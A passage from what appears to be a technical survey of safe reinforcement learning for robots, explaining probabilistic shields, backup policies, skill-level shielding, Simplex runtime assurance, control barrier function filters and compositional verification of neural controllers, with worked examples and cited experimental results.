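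A budget also resolves the earlier problem with metal and glass parts, where the fast version of LOAD had a 1.5% collision risk, the limit was 1% and no single supervisor was best. The materials are equally likely, so the agent can now assign a budget of 1.5% to metal and 0.5% to glass, or the reverse, and average 1%, but it can't assign 1.5% to both. If tests show only that the fast version's collision rate is between 1% and 2%, the shield uses the 2% figure, and using the fast version for metal alone takes up the whole budget.

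Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound and optimal for the model, meaning that it permits every policy that stays within the risk limit and no others. They learn the model's sets of distributions from sampled transitions, so the safety guarantee for the real system holds only with the same confidence as the claim that these sets contain the true probabilities. That confidence level applies only to the system that produced the samples. In their experiments, these shields kept agents within the limit, and rewards improved as the number of samples grew. Shields that relied on a single best estimate of each probability sometimes let the risk exceed the limit.

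### Falling back on a safer policy

A shield can also hand control to a second policy trained only to stay safe. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train this backup policy alongside the one that does the task. At step $t$, the task policy may take an action only if

$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{this action now, then the backup policy}) < \epsilon_t.$$

If the shield's condition is not met, the backup policy chooses the action. The thresholds $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$, the limit for the whole run. The robot provably stays within this limit if the shield can evaluate the condition correctly and the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state.

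The simplest choice is to give each step an equal share of the total risk limit. If the limit is 1% over 1,000 steps, the task policy may take only actions with a risk below one in 100,000. This rule would block an action with a 0.5% risk even if it were the only risky action in the run, whereas the budget method could permit it.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows about the surroundings:

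| Knowledge of the probabilities | How the shield finds the risk | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| exact | calculates it | the limit holds from the start of training |
| estimated from data | looks a fixed number of steps ahead in the estimated model | the limit holds with statistical confidence |
| none | learns an estimate of the risk directly | the estimate converges as data accumulate |

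These results apply to problems small enough to store in tables. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for larger problems using DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of its environment. This version reduced violations in their tests, but its safety guarantee assumes that the neural model is correctly calibrated.

### Estimating safety from images

Robot policies that act on camera images rarely have a finite model, so researchers often replace the winning region with a learned estimate. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses such an estimate only during training, so the finished robot runs without a shield. A vision-language model scores camera frames for hazards such as nearby obstacles, and a second network uses these scores to learn whether the robot can still stay safe. Training then improves the policy's task performance where this estimate is favourable and its estimated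 safety elsewhere. Across five environments, this reduced the accumulated safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method, and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. Tayal and Nambi present safety as a measured result, not a guarantee, because the learned estimate contains errors.

The method that Nguyen and colleagues developed to avoid "safe dead ends" works while the robot is running and leaves the policy unchanged. In its simplest form, their ideal rule weights each action by the chance that the policy can still finish safely afterwards:

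$$q(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid h)\,\Pr(\text{safe completion} \mid h, a),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $\pi$ is the policy. A safe dead end gets a weight of zero, however likely the policy was to choose it.

Calculating this chance exactly would take too long during a run, so their practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough score based on recent events. It intervenes mainly when the policy is about to repeat a move that failed or led to a collision, and then compares about a dozen alternatives. The team tested it on three simulated household tasks, each with one policy trained mainly for success and another trained for safety. The results for the first kind of policy were:

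| Task | Policy alone: success, safety cost | Check of the next move only | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 89.4%, 1.7 | 77.5%, 0.9 | 89.4%, 1.6 |
| Find an object | 78.0%, 8.0 | 67.5%, 0.9 | 75.5%, 3.4 |
| Fetch an object | 48.8%, 15.1 | 30.8%, 3.0 | 51.2%, 10.8 |

Checking only the next move gave the lowest cost, partly because it ended many runs before the task was done. Across all six combinations of task and policy, VICS-G lowered the cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and success never fell by more than 2.5 points.

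It is unclear how much of this came from looking ahead. Removing the look-ahead score while keeping the rest of the method increased violations in five of the six settings. In the sixth, finding an object with the policy trained for success, removing the score improved both safety and success. In a separate test on the fetching task, simulating a few possible futures at one point in each run raised the number of runs that finished without any safety cost from 48 to 52 out of 172. Neither version certifies that an action is safe, and VICS-G never examines a dead end that doesn't trigger an intervention.

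### Shielding whole skills

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) apply a shield when the agent chooses its next skill, which is also when a supervisor acts. Their method, POS, builds on an earlier shield that uses logical rules and sensor readings to calculate the probability that a single action is safe, $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$. The earlier shield usually considers only the next step, so it can miss small risks that add up over a long skill.

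For a skill $o$ that starts in state $s$ and runs for $T_o$ steps, they define

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, once the states and actions are known, safety at one step is independent of safety at the others. The same quantity has a recursive form:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}_{a,s'}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big)\Big].$$

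The first action must be safe. The skill then either ends in the next state $s'$, with probability $\beta_o(s')$, or continues, in which case the rest of the skill must also be safe.

Ascari and colleagues assume that every skill ends within a fixed number of steps $N$. They prove that the equation then has exactly one solution, and that applying its right-hand side repeatedly reaches that solution within $N$ rounds from any initial guess. After $N$ rounds, every run of the skill has ended, so the initial guess no longer affects the result. Without this assumption, any constant value, including zero, would satisfy the equation for a skill that never ended and always acted safely.

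Solving the equation directly would require the probabilities of all state changes. POS instead trains a network, called a critic, on observed steps. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate for the old state toward the safety of the action just taken. If the skill hasn't ended, that safety is first multiplied by the critic's estimate for the new state. The correct values don't depend on how the robot chooses among skills, so the training data can come from any high-level policy. Collecting these data on a physical robot could cause harm, because the critic has to learn from examples of skills going wrong.

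If $\Pi(o \mid s)$ is the probability that the high-level policy chooses skill $o$, POS changes it to

$$\Pi^+(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}.$$

### The LogiCity tests

The team tested POS in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had four skills, each driving it to the next intersection in one direction. On the larger map (43 by 43 cells), it had to avoid a military zone. In about half of the runs it was also school time, and pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise. The team averaged every result over 10 random seeds.

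On this map, POS with a critic trained in advance had almost no violations while the agent learned the task. When the critic learned alongside the agent, POS had 87% fewer violations than an agent that chose among the same skills without a shield, and 83% fewer than an agent whose penalty weight for violations adjusted during training. No other alternative to POS consistently solved the task.

The one-step shield also had few violations on the larger map, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. The shield may not have caused this, because an unshielded agent that chose individual steps failed too. The smaller map allows a fairer comparison, since every method came close to solving it. On that map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move instead of its chosen one, so braking close to pedestrians could fail. POS had 75% fewer violations than the one-step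 shield when the critic learned during the task, and 98% fewer when the critic was trained in advance.

The reductions are large, but they come from two versions of one simulator with only four simple skills. Ascari and colleagues name more realistic driving simulators as a next step.

### Why reweighting doesn't guarantee safety

If the critic's estimates are exact, reweighting never makes the next skill less safe on average. Let $p$ be the safety of the skill that the original policy chooses, and $m$ its average value. After reweighting, the average becomes

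$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{m} = m + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{m} \ge m.$$

The improvement comes from differences between skills, so if every available skill is equally dangerous, reweighting changes nothing.

Reweighting skills by their estimated safety still allows the policy to choose a dangerous skill unless that skill's estimate is exactly zero. Suppose the policy chooses skill A 90% of the time and skill B 10% of the time. A is safe in 20% of runs, and B is always safe. Reweighting lowers the chance of choosing A to 64% and the overall risk from 72% to 51%. A supervisor that refused A would remove the risk entirely, because only B would run.

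Errors in the critic's estimates can make reweighting increase the risk. If the critic rates A as 100% safe and B as 50% safe, the chance of choosing A rises to about 95% and the overall risk to 76%. The proof that the safety equation has one solution doesn't limit the error of a neural critic trained on finite data.

The estimate also covers only what happens until the skill ends, so a skill can receive a perfect score even if it leaves the robot in a position where every next skill is dangerous. A designer could block every skill that scores below a cut-off, but an overestimate could still let a dangerous skill through.

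## Runtime assurance with a backup controller

If a dangerous skill starts, runtime assurance can still intervene while it runs. It adds a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify, and lets the learned skill move the robot only while the backup could take over in time. Engineers therefore don't have to prove anything about the learned skill.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a short checker tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow but verified program sorts the list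 again, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program has bugs.

A robot can't undo a collision, so its safety checks must happen before any harm does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a runtime assurance system with four parts. A primary controller does the task, and may be a neural network, complex software or a human operator. A backup controller continuously computes a safe response. A monitor checks for approaching violations, and a switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the motors.

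A backup controller that can always stop the arm safely may be enough, even if it is bad at the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. It describes this design as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but may carry them out only while the monitored safety conditions hold.

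### Deriving the switching rule

Let $C$ be the set of physical states that satisfy the safety requirement, such as "no collision". The monitor can't wait until the robot is about to leave $C$. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, the recoverable set $R$, which contains the states from which the backup controller keeps the robot inside $C$ from then on under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. A robot that starts in $R$ stays in $R$ under backup control, because if the backup could fail from a later state, it could also fail from the starting state.

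Let $\text{Reach}(x,u)$ be the set of all states that the robot could enter before the next decision if it starts in $x$ and carries out the learned command $u$. The switching rule is

$$\text{run } u \text{ if } \text{Reach}(x,u) \subseteq R; \quad \text{otherwise run the backup.}$$

Suppose the robot starts in $R$. If the learned command passes the check, the robot stays in $R$ until the next decision. If the command fails, the backup runs and keeps the robot in $R$. The same is true at every later decision, so the robot never leaves $R$ and never breaks the safety requirement. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned skill chose $u$.

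Checking only that the robot stays in $C$ would not be enough, because $u$ might leave it outside $R$ at the next decision, where some disturbance could cause harm even if the monitor then switched to the backup. If the monitor can switch only at decision times, the states between decisions need only be safe. Requiring them to be recoverable too lets the backup take over early, for example if the learned program crashes.

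The recoverable set resembles the winning region that a shield computes, but it depends on one particular backup. A robot with a better backup has a larger recoverable set, so its monitor interrupts the learned skill less often.

### Eight centimetres of clearance

Suppose an arm moves straight toward a fixed obstacle at 0.4 m/s. The backup brakes at 2 m/s², and the monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. With speed $v$ and braking rate $a$, the arm can stop in time if its clearance is at least $v^2/2a$, which is 4 cm here. If the learned command keeps the speed constant, the arm also travels 4 cm before the next decision. With $T$ for the time between decisions, the command may run only if the clearance is at least

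$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.4 \times 0.1 + \frac{0.4^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.08 \text{ m}.$$

The monitor has to switch to the backup when the clearance is 7 cm. The arm needs only 4 cm to stop, but waiting one more interval would leave it 3 cm.

The required clearance depends on the command as well as the current speed, so the monitor has to check both. An arm moving at 0.2 m/s needs 3 cm if the learned command holds its speed constant. If the command accelerates the arm toward the obstacle at 2 m/s², it needs 7 cm, because it will travel 3 cm and reach 0.4 m/s before the monitor can intervene.

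Making decisions more often reduces the required clearance only up to a point. With a decision every millisecond, the arm at 0.4 m/s still needs just over 4 cm, nearly all of it for braking. An approaching obstacle has a far larger effect. If the hand in the earlier example approaches at 2 m/s, the required clearance rises to 68 cm.

### Finding the recoverable set

A formula gives the recoverable set for an arm moving along a line, but few robots are that simple. Hobbs and colleagues describe two general approaches. Engineers can compute the set in advance and let the monitor look up each state, but the computation may become intractable for a robot with many joints. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the learned command for one interval and then the backup, checking that the motion stays safe and ends in a small set of states known to be safe, such as standstill. This takes less preparation,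 but errors in the simulation can grow with the length of the backup manoeuvre.

With simulation, the backup controller can be a neural network. The monitor checks each escape plan the network proposes, and the robot stores the latest plan that passed. If the network later fails to find a safe plan, the robot carries out the stored one. A learned skill for backing away from an obstacle could therefore serve as a backup without a proof that it always works, as long as the robot has a checked plan before it starts.

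Stopping is not always safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup controller may fly it in a circle. A robot arm that has pinned somebody against a table may keep pressing if it freezes, so its backup would need to move the arm away or release the pressure.

Damage can also make a precomputed recoverable set too large. If a brake wears out and the arm decelerates at only 1 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 8 cm to stop from 0.4 m/s, and the switching rule above intervenes too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses part of this problem with a system designed to handle a class of software and physical failures. The system switches to the backup if the robot's state approaches the edge of its safe envelope or if a separate monitor detects too much uncertainty.

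Designers can instead set the switching threshold from tests. Zheng and colleagues accept this as a way to calibrate a monitor, but caution that an empirical threshold is not a formal guarantee.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching straight to full braking can be abrupt. Near the edge of the recoverable set, the system may also switch back and forth quickly, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. This can wear out motors and interrupt other equipment. A filter based on a control barrier function avoids the switch by changing the learned command only as much as needed for safety.

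Suppose the robot's state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, so that the command $u$ has a linear effect on the motion. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each moment, the filter finds the command closest to the learned one that the motors can produce and that satisfies

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

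The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is increasing, with $\alpha(0)=0$, so $h$ can fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. If the inequality always holds, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The inequality is linear in $u$, so finding the closest command is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

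For the braking arm, let $d$ be the clearance and $u$ the acceleration toward the obstacle. A suitable choice is $h = 2ad - v^2$, which is positive when the arm has more than enough room to stop. (Clearance alone would not work as $h$, because acceleration affects its rate of change only indirectly, through the speed.) With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the inequality becomes

$$u \le \frac{\gamma h}{2v} - a.$$

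If $\gamma$ is 10 per second, the filter and the switching rule treat an arm moving at 0.4 m/s as follows:

| Clearance | Highest acceleration the filter permits | Switching rule, if the learned command keeps the speed constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 m/s² | runs the learned command |
| 8 cm | 0 | runs the learned command |
| 6 cm | −1 m/s² | brakes at 2 m/s² |
| 4 cm | −2 m/s² | brakes at 2 m/s² |

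The filter starts braking gently and reaches full braking only when the arm has no room left. A larger $\gamma$ would let the arm keep its speed longer and then brake harder.

This safety proof requires the inequality to hold at every instant. Suppose the filter updates only every 0.1 seconds, and the learned skill accelerates the arm at the full 1 m/s² permitted at 10 cm. At the next update, the arm is 5.5 cm from the obstacle and moving at 0.5 m/s, but it needs 6.25 cm to stop. The filter therefore has to update much more often or include a margin for what happens between updates, as the switching rule does.

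### When no command satisfies every constraint

A filter can guarantee safety only if a suitable command exists. For every state in the safe set, the designer needs

$$\max_{u \in U}\; \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $U$ contains the commands that the motors can carry out. The braking arm always meets this condition, because full braking satisfies the inequality everywhere in the safe set.

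Now suppose the arm is carrying a full cup, which spills if the arm slows down at more than 1 m/s². At 0.4 m/s and 4 cm of clearance, avoiding the obstacle requires braking at 2 m/s², so the filter can't find a command that satisfies both constraints, even though each is reasonable by itself. At this speed, the conflict begins at 6 cm of clearance.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) studies conflicts of this kind, in which several safety constraints limit the same direction of command. With limited motors, some states may have no command that satisfies every constraint. The paper derives exact conditions for when such a command exists, mainly for systems with linear equations of motion. For the cup, the designer can avoid the conflict by computing $h$ with the gentler braking rate. The arm then has to keep at least 8 cm of clearance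 at 0.4 m/s instead of 4 cm, so gentle braking is always enough.

If a conflict occurs while the robot is moving, the filter must still output a command. Designers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty in the objective. The optimisation then always has a solution, but the resulting command may be unsafe. A Simplex switch to a verified backup would be safer if it happens while the robot is still in the backup's recoverable set.

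An optimisation program may also fail to find a command that does exist. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) point out in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that general-purpose solvers don't directly distinguish such a failure from a real conflict. For a single safety constraint and separate limits on each motor, they give an exact test and an algorithm with a fixed maximum number of steps. The test sets every motor to whichever limit helps most, and if the constraint still fails, no command can satisfy it. With seven motors, the algorithm has to consider at most 14 points at which a motor reaches or leaves a limit.

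### What aviation has learned

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Simplex terms, the pilot was the primary controller and the collision avoidance system was the backup.

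The system repeatedly predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. It takes over if the predicted path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground. This is the simulation-based switching rule, with one fixed manoeuvre as the backup. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots' trust depended partly on the manoeuvre being familiar from their training.

The design requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering, and to prevent collisions. One pilot explained that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. The designers therefore studied when pilots themselves would pull up, and aimed to intervene only after an alert pilot would have acted. Operators may likewise turn off the safety system of a robot that often stops for no visible reason.

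The monitor also needs correct data. If the navigation sensors failed, the F-16's system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore doesn't activate when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, sets out similar principles, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It covers aircraft functions that lack the usual evidence of safe design, including machine learning. A safety monitor tracks such a function and can switch to a backup, called a "recovery function". Another component checks the incoming data, for example by comparing readings from several sensors.

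The standard requires designers to determine where the whole arrangement works. If $D_M$ contains the conditions in which the monitors can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{RF}$ those in which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the system's coverage is

$$D_{RTA} = D_M \cap D_{RF}.$$

The aircraft may rely on runtime assurance only within this intersection. Similarly, if a robot arm's sensors detected people only in front of it and its backup were verified only for an empty gripper, runtime assurance would cover only people in front of the arm while its gripper is empty. The designer has to compute the two sets because they depend on the aircraft.

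ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It advises them to prevent frequent switching and not to use runtime assurance to compensate for a poorly designed primary function. If several backups are available, the monitor needs a rule for choosing among them, which can be difficult to design. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an aircraft may have to climb into forbidden airspace to avoid the ground, so a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may break another safety rule.

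### A symbolic supervisor for demonstrated motions

The backup controller in the October 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues can steer the robot around obstacles and continue toward the goal instead of just stopping. In the study, a person demonstrates a motion, a learning method turns the demonstrations into a general rule for how the arm should move, and an ordinary controller follows that rule. The supervisor checks the ordinary controller's commands and replaces those it can't certify.

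The team computes a winning set $W$ from the finite grid of positions and velocities. For every cell in $W$, the symbolic controller has accelerations that lead safely to the goal. Ten times a second in the simulations, the supervisor predicts where the proposed command could take the arm before the next decision, accounting for disturbances. The command runs only if every cell in that prediction belongs to $W$. Otherwise the supervisor chooses a certified acceleration that stays close to the learned motion, and the arm returns to its original path after passing the obstacle.

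Kumar and colleagues treat a command that passes this check as both safe and goal-reaching. But the check alone ensures only that the goal remains reachable, much as the nonblocking property does. A learned motion that kept circling inside $W$ would pass every time and never reach the goal. The guarantee of reaching the goal applies more clearly when the symbolic controller is in control.

The team tested the supervisor in 300 simulated trials, in which an arm traced shapes from a handwriting dataset. Of these, 217 had fixed obstacles and 98 included disturbances that pushed the arm off course. The comparison method used a control barrier function for safety and a related function to guide the arm to the goal:

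| | Symbolic supervisor | Barrier-function baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 95.67% | 65.67% |
| Collisions | 0% | 18% |
| Acceleration limit exceeded | 0% | 43.33% |
| Returned to the learned path | 93.33% | 53.33% |

The baseline's safety constraints had slack, so it could output an unsafe command when they conflicted. It also kept the settings from an earlier paper. Its collisions therefore don't show that a strict, well-tuned barrier filter would do as badly. The baseline moved more smoothly than the symbolic supervisor, probably because the supervisor can choose only from a finite list of accelerations.

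The supervisor failed in 13 trials, 12 of them with motions learned by a neural network. The main causes were timeouts and joints that reached their limits. The finite model describes the position and velocity of the arm's hand but leaves out the joints, so a hand movement that is safe in the model may require a joint to bend too far.

Zero collisions in 217 trials with obstacles would by itself be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, at 95% confidence and if the trials were independent. The theorem makes a stronger claim, but only under five conditions:

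1. The finite model includes every state that the modelled arm could reach by the next decision.
2. The safe and goal regions in the model correctly represent the physical ones, so a cell that counts as safe contains no unsafe position.
3. The difference between the commanded and actual acceleration stays within the assumed disturbance bound.
4. The map of the workspace and its obstacles, with its safety margin, matches the real surroundings.
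5. The safety margin is large enough to cover the hand and any tool it holds, because the model treats the hand as a point.

The first two conditions establish the refinement relation between the model and the robot. The others depend on measurements and hardware. The fifth applies only to the hand and tool, so the guarantee doesn't cover collisions between the arm's elbow and an obstacle.

For moving obstacles, the team uses an online version that recomputes the winning set as the arm moves. This adds two more conditions. The surroundings must not change faster than the supervisor can update its controller, and every computation must find a solution. If a computation finds none, the arm may carry out the learned controller's command without a certificate. A Simplex system would normally switch to its backup. A stopping manoeuvre the robot had already checked would be a better default, as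 long as no obstacle had moved into its path.

The team also ran the system on a physical Franka arm while a person pushed it by hand. In the online test, the arm avoided a moving virtual obstacle while the system requested a new controller every 0.4 seconds. An obstacle moving at 1 m/s travels 40 cm in that time, so the supervisor has to predict the obstacle's motion as well as detect its position. In the two reported runs, one offline and one online, the arm reached the goal within the 1 cm tolerance in each direction.

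### Handing control back without losing progress

After the backup has made the robot safe, it should usually return control to the learned skill. If it does so too early, the skill may repeat the action that caused the switch. Suppose the learned skill moves a vehicle 1 metre farther from its goal each time before the monitor intervenes, and the backup moves it back only half a metre before returning control. The vehicle stays safe, but after ten rounds it is 5 metres farther from the goal than at the start.

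*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) prevents this by requiring progress on a function $V$ that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. After each learned action, the monitor checks whether $V$ has fallen by a required amount. If it hasn't, the recovery controller takes over. Any increase in $V$ caused by the rejected action is called a debt, and the recovery controller must reduce $V$ by more than the largest possible debt before the learned policy may resume.

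Let $\Delta$ be the largest increase that a rejected action can cause, $\delta$ the reduction that recovery must achieve, and $B_j$ the value of $V$ when recovery number $j$ begins. When the learned policy resumes, $V$ is at most $B_j - \delta$. Accepted actions reduce it further, and the next rejected action can add at most $\Delta$. Therefore

$$B_{j+1} \le B_j - (\delta - \Delta).$$

If $\delta > \Delta$, each recovery begins closer to the goal, as measured by $V$, than the one before. $V$ can't fall below zero, so there can be at most $1 + V_{\max}/(\delta-\Delta)$ recoveries. For example, if $V_{\max}=10$, $\Delta=1$ and $\delta=1.5$, there can be at most 21. Shahna and colleagues also prove that each period of learned or recovery control ends after finitely many steps, so the robot reaches its goal in finite time. This guarantee is much stronger than a guarantee that the goal remains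 reachable, but it requires much more knowledge about both controllers.

The monitor rejects a learned action only after the robot has carried it out. The theorem therefore requires every rejected action to end in a state from which the recovery controller works. This condition doesn't cover the motion before that state, so collisions during the action would need a separate check.

The robot reached its goal in all 20 simulated runs with the rule, and in 18 of 20 without it, given the same starting positions and disturbances. The other two runs ended because the supervisor found no permitted way to continue, which doesn't necessarily mean the robot was in danger. A difference of two runs is weak evidence that the rule helps. The learned policy and the recovery controller, each used alone, also reached the goal in all 20 runs, so this task didn't need a supervisor.

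Without the rule, 742 of 796 returns to learned control happened before recovery had made up enough lost progress, yet the robot still usually reached its goal. So although the rule is sufficient for progress under the theorem's conditions, it is often unnecessary in practice.

The team then ran 24 trials with a 6,000 kg mobile robot on asphalt and soft ground. The supervisor made a decision every 0.05 seconds. The recovery controller intervened eight times, and each time it met the repayment rule and returned control to the learned policy. The trials did not verify the theorem's conditions for this robot. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the robot's state, but the robot estimated its position from camera images. Applying the guarantee would also require justified limits on how far the robot's actual motion can depart from the model.

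## Combining the layers: what each must promise the others

Runtime assurance can keep an arm from hitting an obstacle, but its model of positions and velocities may leave out how many parts are on the tray. The supervisor tracks the parts but can't correct the arm in mid-motion. A designer who wants both kinds of protection has to connect two proofs. A skill contract connects them by stating what a skill will do if it starts from its entry set.

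### A proof that advances one skill at a time

Suppose that every skill, when it starts from its entry set, meets three conditions:

1. The robot stays safe while the skill runs.
2. The skill ends within a fixed time.
3. The skill ends with a listed outcome, in a physical state that matches the model's state after that outcome.

Suppose also that the supervisor receives the correct outcome of each skill before the next one starts, and nothing relevant changes while the robot waits. Finally, the supervisor permits a skill only if every physical state matching the current model state lies in the skill's entry set, and it never lets the model enter a forbidden state.

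Any sequence of skills that the supervisor permits is then safe. The proof is by induction over skill executions. The robot starts in a safe state that matches the model's initial state. Suppose it has been safe for $n$ executions and its physical state matches the current model state $q$. If the supervisor now permits a skill, the robot is in that skill's entry set. By the skill's contract, the robot stays safe while the skill runs and ends in a state that matches the model's next state $q'$. The report is correct, so the supervisor moves to $q'$ too. Since $q'$ is not a forbidden state, the claim holds for $n+1$ executions.

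This is the earlier proof that safety in the model implies safety on the robot, with each step being a whole skill execution. The proof doesn't use the time limit, because a skill that ran forever without causing harm would be safe. The limit matters for progress, since the supervisor can't start anything else until the skill ends.

Different parts of the system have to meet the conditions:

| Condition | What usually meets it | How it can fail on the tray |
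|---|---|---|
| Safe motion | runtime assurance, a shield or a proof about the skill | LOAD swings the part into a bystander |
| Bounded duration | a timer that stops the skill | nobody connected the timer to UNLOAD |
| Listed outcome | training and testing of the skill | the part rolls under the tray |
| Correct report | a sensor or learned detector | the detector reports a full tray as empty |
| No change while waiting | fences, locks or extra events in the model | a worker puts a part on the tray |
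| Suitable starts only | the supervisor | the designer gave UNLOAD too large an entry set |

Meeting one condition can break another. If a backup controller stops LOAD halfway and "stopped" is not on LOAD's list of outcomes, the robot has moved safely but the third condition fails. The designer has to add an outcome for every intervention, including a time-out.

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of argument for a simulated racing car. It proves that a car entering a track segment within a certain region drives through it safely and enters the next segment within a suitable region. The car can therefore complete any track built from straight segments and four kinds of turn. The car needs no supervisor because every segment's exit region fits every other segment's entry region. In the tray example,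 however, LOAD ends in states from which another LOAD must not start, so something has to restrict the order of the skills.

### Verifying a network together with the robot's motion

The most demanding way to establish a contract is to verify the neural network together with the equations of motion. Ivanov and colleagues' car has four state variables, and its networks receive 21 laser distance readings instead of the 1,081 in a full scan, because the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the number of readings.

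For each turn, the team divided the entry region into 1,000 pieces and checked them separately. A piece took 6 to 12 hours on average, depending on the turn. At one processor core per piece, the four turns would occupy their 80-core machine for about 19 days. The networks took up about 5% of the time. Much of the difficulty came from the car's motion and the different walls that each laser ray might hit.

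Another network predicts which kind of segment the car is in, and it sometimes makes mistakes. The team verified the car with this network included, so the proof covers those mistakes and doesn't assume the predictions are correct. They could do this because they had a model of what the laser would measure from each position. Designers rarely have a comparable model for a camera in a cluttered room.

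Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the proof differently. Let $N$ be the network, $S$ the ordinary software around it, $W$ the physical world and $\Phi$ the safety requirement. They look for a property $\psi$ of the network alone such that

$$\psi(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \forall f:\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f))).$$

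A specialised solver checks the first statement. People prove the second in a form that a proof assistant, a program for checking mathematical proofs, can verify step by step.

In one example, a car steers against a crosswind using a noisy position sensor. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. If $x_0$ is the current reading and $x_1$ the previous one, the network has to satisfy

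$$|N(x_0,x_1) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$$

whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The car then never leaves the road, however long it drives. The team completed this proof in four proof assistants.

Their larger example is a device that chooses antibiotic doses from five patient measurements, using a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. About 1,200 lines of proof establish that the drug concentration in the model never exceeds a safe limit. Daggitt and colleagues note that tools that analyse the network and physical system together rarely handle more than a few hundred time steps, whereas this proof holds over any length of time. But the proof assistant accepts the solver's answer about the network without checking it. The model also treats the body as a single compartment, which may not describe a real patient accurately.

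Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a network and its certificate together. They certify contraction, which means that two runs of the system converge at a guaranteed rate:

$$d(x(t),x'(t)) \le e^{-ct}\,d(x(0),x'(0)),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance that the method also learns. This could help with skill contracts, because a contracting skill turns a wide set of starting states into a narrower set of final ones.

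They applied the method to a drone model with 10 state variables. The controller and the distance measure each used a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training and certification took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified rate was only 0.1 per second. Given the limits they set on $d$, the ordinary distance between two runs could grow about sevenfold at first and take 20 seconds to return to its starting value.

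The certificate also applies only while the runs, and the shortest paths between them, stay inside the verified region. The method doesn't yet guarantee this, and some test flights left the region before returning. The method also doesn't limit the motor commands. Before using the result as a contract for safe motion, a designer would have to prove that the runs and paths stay in the region and that the motor commands stay within limits.

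### Filtering commands or measuring results

A run-time filter can keep the motion safe without any need to analyse the network. Kumar and colleagues recently built one for a robot arm, a certified motion supervisor that uses a finite model of the hand's position and velocity. With such a filter, the designer still has to establish the time limit and the list of outcomes separately. Ivanov and colleagues point out that someone also has to provide the safe controller that overrides the network, which may be difficult for a complicated robot.

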